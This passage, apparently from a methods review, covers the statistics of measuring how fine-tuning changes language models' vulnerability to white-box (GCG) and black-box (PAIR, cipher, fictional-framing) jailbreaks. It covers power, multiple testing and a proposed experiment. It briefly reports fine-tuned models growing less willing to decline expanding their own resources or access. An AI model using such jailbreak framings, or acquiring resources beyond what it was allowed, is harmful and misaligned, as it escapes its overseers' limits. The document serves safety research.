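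β₃ can't be tested properly without the term sⱼ. Without it, the regression counts every request as new evidence about the method, so the margin of error keeps shrinking as requests are added, even with one run per method. Even with sⱼ included, the regression can't separate it from β₃ if there is only one run per method.

Even without variation between runs, exp(β₃) usually differs from the ratio of odds ratios calculated from the four ASRs, because requests vary in difficulty. Comparing each request only with itself gives an odds ratio of 12/2 = 6 for the white-box rise and 25/15 = 1.67 for the black-box rise. The ratio between them is 3.6, compared with 2.24 from the ASRs alone. To get the interaction in percentage points, the researcher also has to average the regression's predicted ASRs over requests and runs.

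Chen and colleagues fitted a simpler regression of this type, with terms for the kind of image, the attacked model, the interaction between the two, and the request. A request one standard deviation easier than average had about twice the odds of success. They treated the five models as fixed, so the results apply only to them. One model gave no harmful answers under one condition, which produced a very large contrast in log odds. The researchers used the regression as a summary and relied mainly on paired tests. With only five fine-tuning runs per method, the t-test on runs is a similarly useful check on a mixed model.

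### Several attacks, several tests

If a study's only white-box attack is GCG, its result may not hold for other white-box attacks. After one LoRA training run, the five gradient attacks on Sun and colleagues' code-checking model ranged from much stronger to much weaker than before.

Prompt attacks can differ as sharply. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, gave seven models 50 prompts from each of five families, all black-box. When the prompts disguised the request with ciphers, altered spelling or other languages, the ASR was 60% for Llama-3.2-3B and 64% for Llama-3-8B. When the prompts used a hypothetical or fictional frame, the ASRs were 82% and 18%. Llama-3.2-3B's ASR was therefore 4 points lower than Llama-3-8B's under the first attack and 64 points higher under the second, a 68-point change between two attacks with the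 same access. The standard error of that change is about 12 points, so it is too large to be chance, even though it is one of the largest of 210 such comparisons in the data. The judge counted partly harmful answers as successes and had not been checked against human labels.

A regression can include a random effect for each attack, but two or three attacks per type are too few to estimate how much attacks vary. Averaging over named attacks and reporting the result for each one is safer, though the conclusion then applies only to those attacks.

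Testing every attack separately raises the risk of false positives. With 20 independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 is 64%. Holm's procedure keeps that chance to at most 5%. The researcher sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, compares the first with a limit of 0.05/m, the second with 0.05/(m − 1), and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its limit. For p-values of 0.012, 0.02 and 0.20, the limits are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05, so the first two results are significant. The simpler Bonferroni correction compares every p-value with 0.017, so only the first would be significant.

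*evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language model evaluations, applies Holm's procedure to every pair of models, including pairs a researcher might not report. It also offers the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among significant results and is better suited to exploration. If researchers name one main test before seeing the data, such as the interaction averaged over all attacks, that test needs no correction for multiple comparisons.

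### Claims of no difference

To show that fine-tuning affects both attacks alike, a researcher needs an equivalence test, because a non-significant interaction isn't enough. The researcher chooses the largest interaction that would be too small to matter and checks whether the interaction's 90% confidence interval lies entirely within that margin on either side of zero. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because the procedure consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level.

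In the paired version of the invented experiment, the 90% interval is about ±12 points. That is narrow enough to rule out larger interactions, but too wide to show that any interaction is below five points. The experimenter would need about 1,800 requests to have an 80% chance of showing that if the true interaction is zero, before allowing for variation between runs.

Kaplan reports the largest change consistent with each null result, using ±5 points as a reference, though this figure wasn't fixed before the measurements. Chen and colleagues also used a five-point margin, which they chose after measuring. Their effect was 7.4 points, with a 95% interval from 2.2 to 12.5. Because the interval excludes zero but extends both below and above five, they describe the effect as small rather than as zero or large.

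### How many requests an interaction needs

To detect a difference of δ with 80% power at the 5% level, an experiment with separate requests in each condition needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × Σp(1 − p) / δ²

requests per condition, where the sum covers every ASR in the comparison. The table applies this to a ten-point difference, with the noise taken from the invented rates.

| Comparison | Variance term | Requests per condition |
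|---|---|---|
| White-box, before and after | 0.175 | 140 |
| Black-box, before and after | 0.490 | 385 |
| Interaction, separate requests | 0.665 | 520 |
| Interaction, same requests throughout | 0.520 | 410 |

When each condition uses separate requests, detecting the interaction takes as many requests per condition as the two effects would need in total, because the interaction estimate includes the noise of both. A ten-point interaction is also large when the effects are only ten points. Detecting a five-point interaction would take four times as many requests as a ten-point one, or about 2,100 per condition. With the 100 requests in the invented table, an unpaired test would reliably detect only interactions of about 23 points or more.

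Many published tests are too small to detect even the effect on a single attack type, let alone a difference between two. Kaplan used 35 harmful requests, which was enough to detect only changes of 11 to 23 percentage points. After LoRA training on correct medical advice, the refusal rate of Qwen3.5-9B fell from 87% to 79%, a drop that the test couldn't distinguish from noise. Chen and colleagues estimate that their 313 requests could detect effects of 6 to 10 points, and they propose using 830 in a repeat study to detect effects of 6 points. Detecting a 6-point difference between two equally noisy effects would take about twice as many requests.

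In *GuidedBench*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) justify their sample size, which few researchers do. They selected and revised 200 harmful questions from a pool of 1,823, and used a bootstrap to argue that adding more would do little to narrow the interval around an ASR. That argument applies to a single rate, but an interaction combines four and is estimated less precisely. At an ASR of 30%, roughly the highest that any attack reached on this benchmark, 200 yes-or-no results give a standard error of 3.2 points. An interaction between four such rates has a standard error of 6.5 points without pairing, so the test could reliably detect only interactions of about 18 points or more.

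The real noise on GuidedBench is probably lower, because its scores are fractions. Researchers listed the key items and steps that a harmful answer to each question would contain, and the score is the share that appears in the response. They tested six black-box and four white-box attacks on five models, so running the benchmark on fine-tuned versions of those models would provide data for an interaction test. Planning that test would require the formula above or a simulation, because the power function in *evalci* is designed for a gap between two rates.

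### Recent practice

Chen and colleagues' analysis is unusually careful. In their main comparisons, they kept the harmful text the same, collected three answers to each request, and used permutation tests to compare results within each request. Five of their 13 tests remained significant after Holm's correction for multiple comparisons. They disclose that they adopted the three-answer rule after seeing results from single answers.

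Even so, they don't test the interaction in an experiment well suited to it, where they varied both the size of the harmful text and whether solid-colour panels surrounded it. The table shows how much adding the panels raised ASR.

| Model | Full-size text | Quarter-size text | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | +12.5 | +9.9 | −2.6 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | +2.9 | +30.6 | +27.7 |

The paper describes the effect on Gemma as stronger with full-size text, but the difference is only 2.6 points, and its standard error is nearly four points, judging from the published intervals. The interaction on GLM is more than six standard errors from zero, so a formal test would almost certainly have detected it. However, the GLM figures may contain an error, because the paper says that shrinking the text without panels raises the ASR by five points, while the ASRs it prints fall by 23 points.

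Niloy and Rahaman gave all seven models the same 250 prompts but compared the models with Mann-Whitney tests, which treat the results as unpaired. They didn't correct for multiple testing because they considered the study exploratory. Of the 21 pairs of models, 14 differed at p < 0.05. For yes-or-no results, a Mann-Whitney test is nearly the same as a two-proportion test, and running two-proportion tests on the published rates also gives 14 significant pairs. Correcting for multiple testing with Holm's procedure leaves nine, six of which involve Mistral-7B, by far the most vulnerable model. Some of the other five might be significant in paired tests, but those require the results for each prompt.

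Kaplan's study is closer to the design needed here because it tests the same fine-tuned models under two conditions. Kaplan used LoRA to train Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, varying the share that was harmful, and asked questions with step-by-step reasoning on and off. One set of questions tested whether the model would decline to expand its own resources or access. Compared with training on correct advice, training on 75% harmful advice lowered the share of good answers to these questions by one point with reasoning on and 30 points with reasoning off.

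Kaplan also checked the method by sampling every model twice, since the true difference between two samples of the same model is zero. On the same set of questions, the 95% interval wrongly excluded zero for two of 40 models, the number expected by chance. A jailbreak study could run the same check by attacking each model twice.

### A design for the missing experiment

An experiment on LoRA and attack type could replace Kaplan's two reasoning settings with white-box and black-box attacks, and add full fine-tuning for comparison.

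| Part of the experiment | Choice |
|---|---|
| Starting models | Three chat models from different families that refuse nearly all plain requests |
| Methods | Full fine-tuning and LoRA on all linear layers, with the same harmless data and a learning rate tuned for each |
| Amount of training | Compare models at the same task score |
| Runs | Five per method for each starting model, giving 30 fine-tuned models |
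| Requests | The same 200 for every model |
| White-box attacks | GCG and one other gradient-based attack, recomputed for every model |
| Black-box attacks | PAIR, run afresh on every model, and a fixed set of templates |
| Attack budgets | Set on the starting models with separate requests, so that each attack succeeds 30 to 50% of the time |
| Checks | Plain requests with as many attempts as the attacks, a second round of attacks on some models, and human labels for each method and attack |

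The main result would be the interaction between fine-tuning method and attack type, measured in percentage points. For each run, the experimenter subtracts the average of the two black-box ASRs from the average of the two white-box ASRs. A t-test then compares these differences between the 15 LoRA runs and the 15 fully fine-tuned runs, adjusting for the starting model. The mixed model provides a second analysis of the interaction on the odds scale, and Holm's procedure corrects for multiple comparisons in the tests of individual attacks and starting models. The experimenter should choose the main test and the equivalence margin before training begins.

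Suppose the gap between white-box and black-box ASRs varies by five points from run to run, and 200 requests add about 3.5 points of sampling noise. The interaction then has a standard error of about 2.2 points, and the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an interaction of 6.5 points. An estimate of zero would rule out interactions larger than about four points. With only one starting model, the smallest reliably detectable interaction would be about 12 points. A small pilot could check the assumed variation between runs.

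The 12,000 gradient searches would take up most of the computing time. Each would take roughly seven or eight minutes for a seven-billion-parameter model on a graphics card that sustains 400 trillion operations per second, assuming as many evaluations as Nguyen and colleagues allowed GCG and about 100 tokens per evaluation. All the searches together would take about 1,500 hours on one card. If that is too long, it would be better to reduce the number of requests before the number of runs. Halving the requests would raise the standard error from 2.2 to about 2.6 points, compared with about 3.1 for halving the runs.
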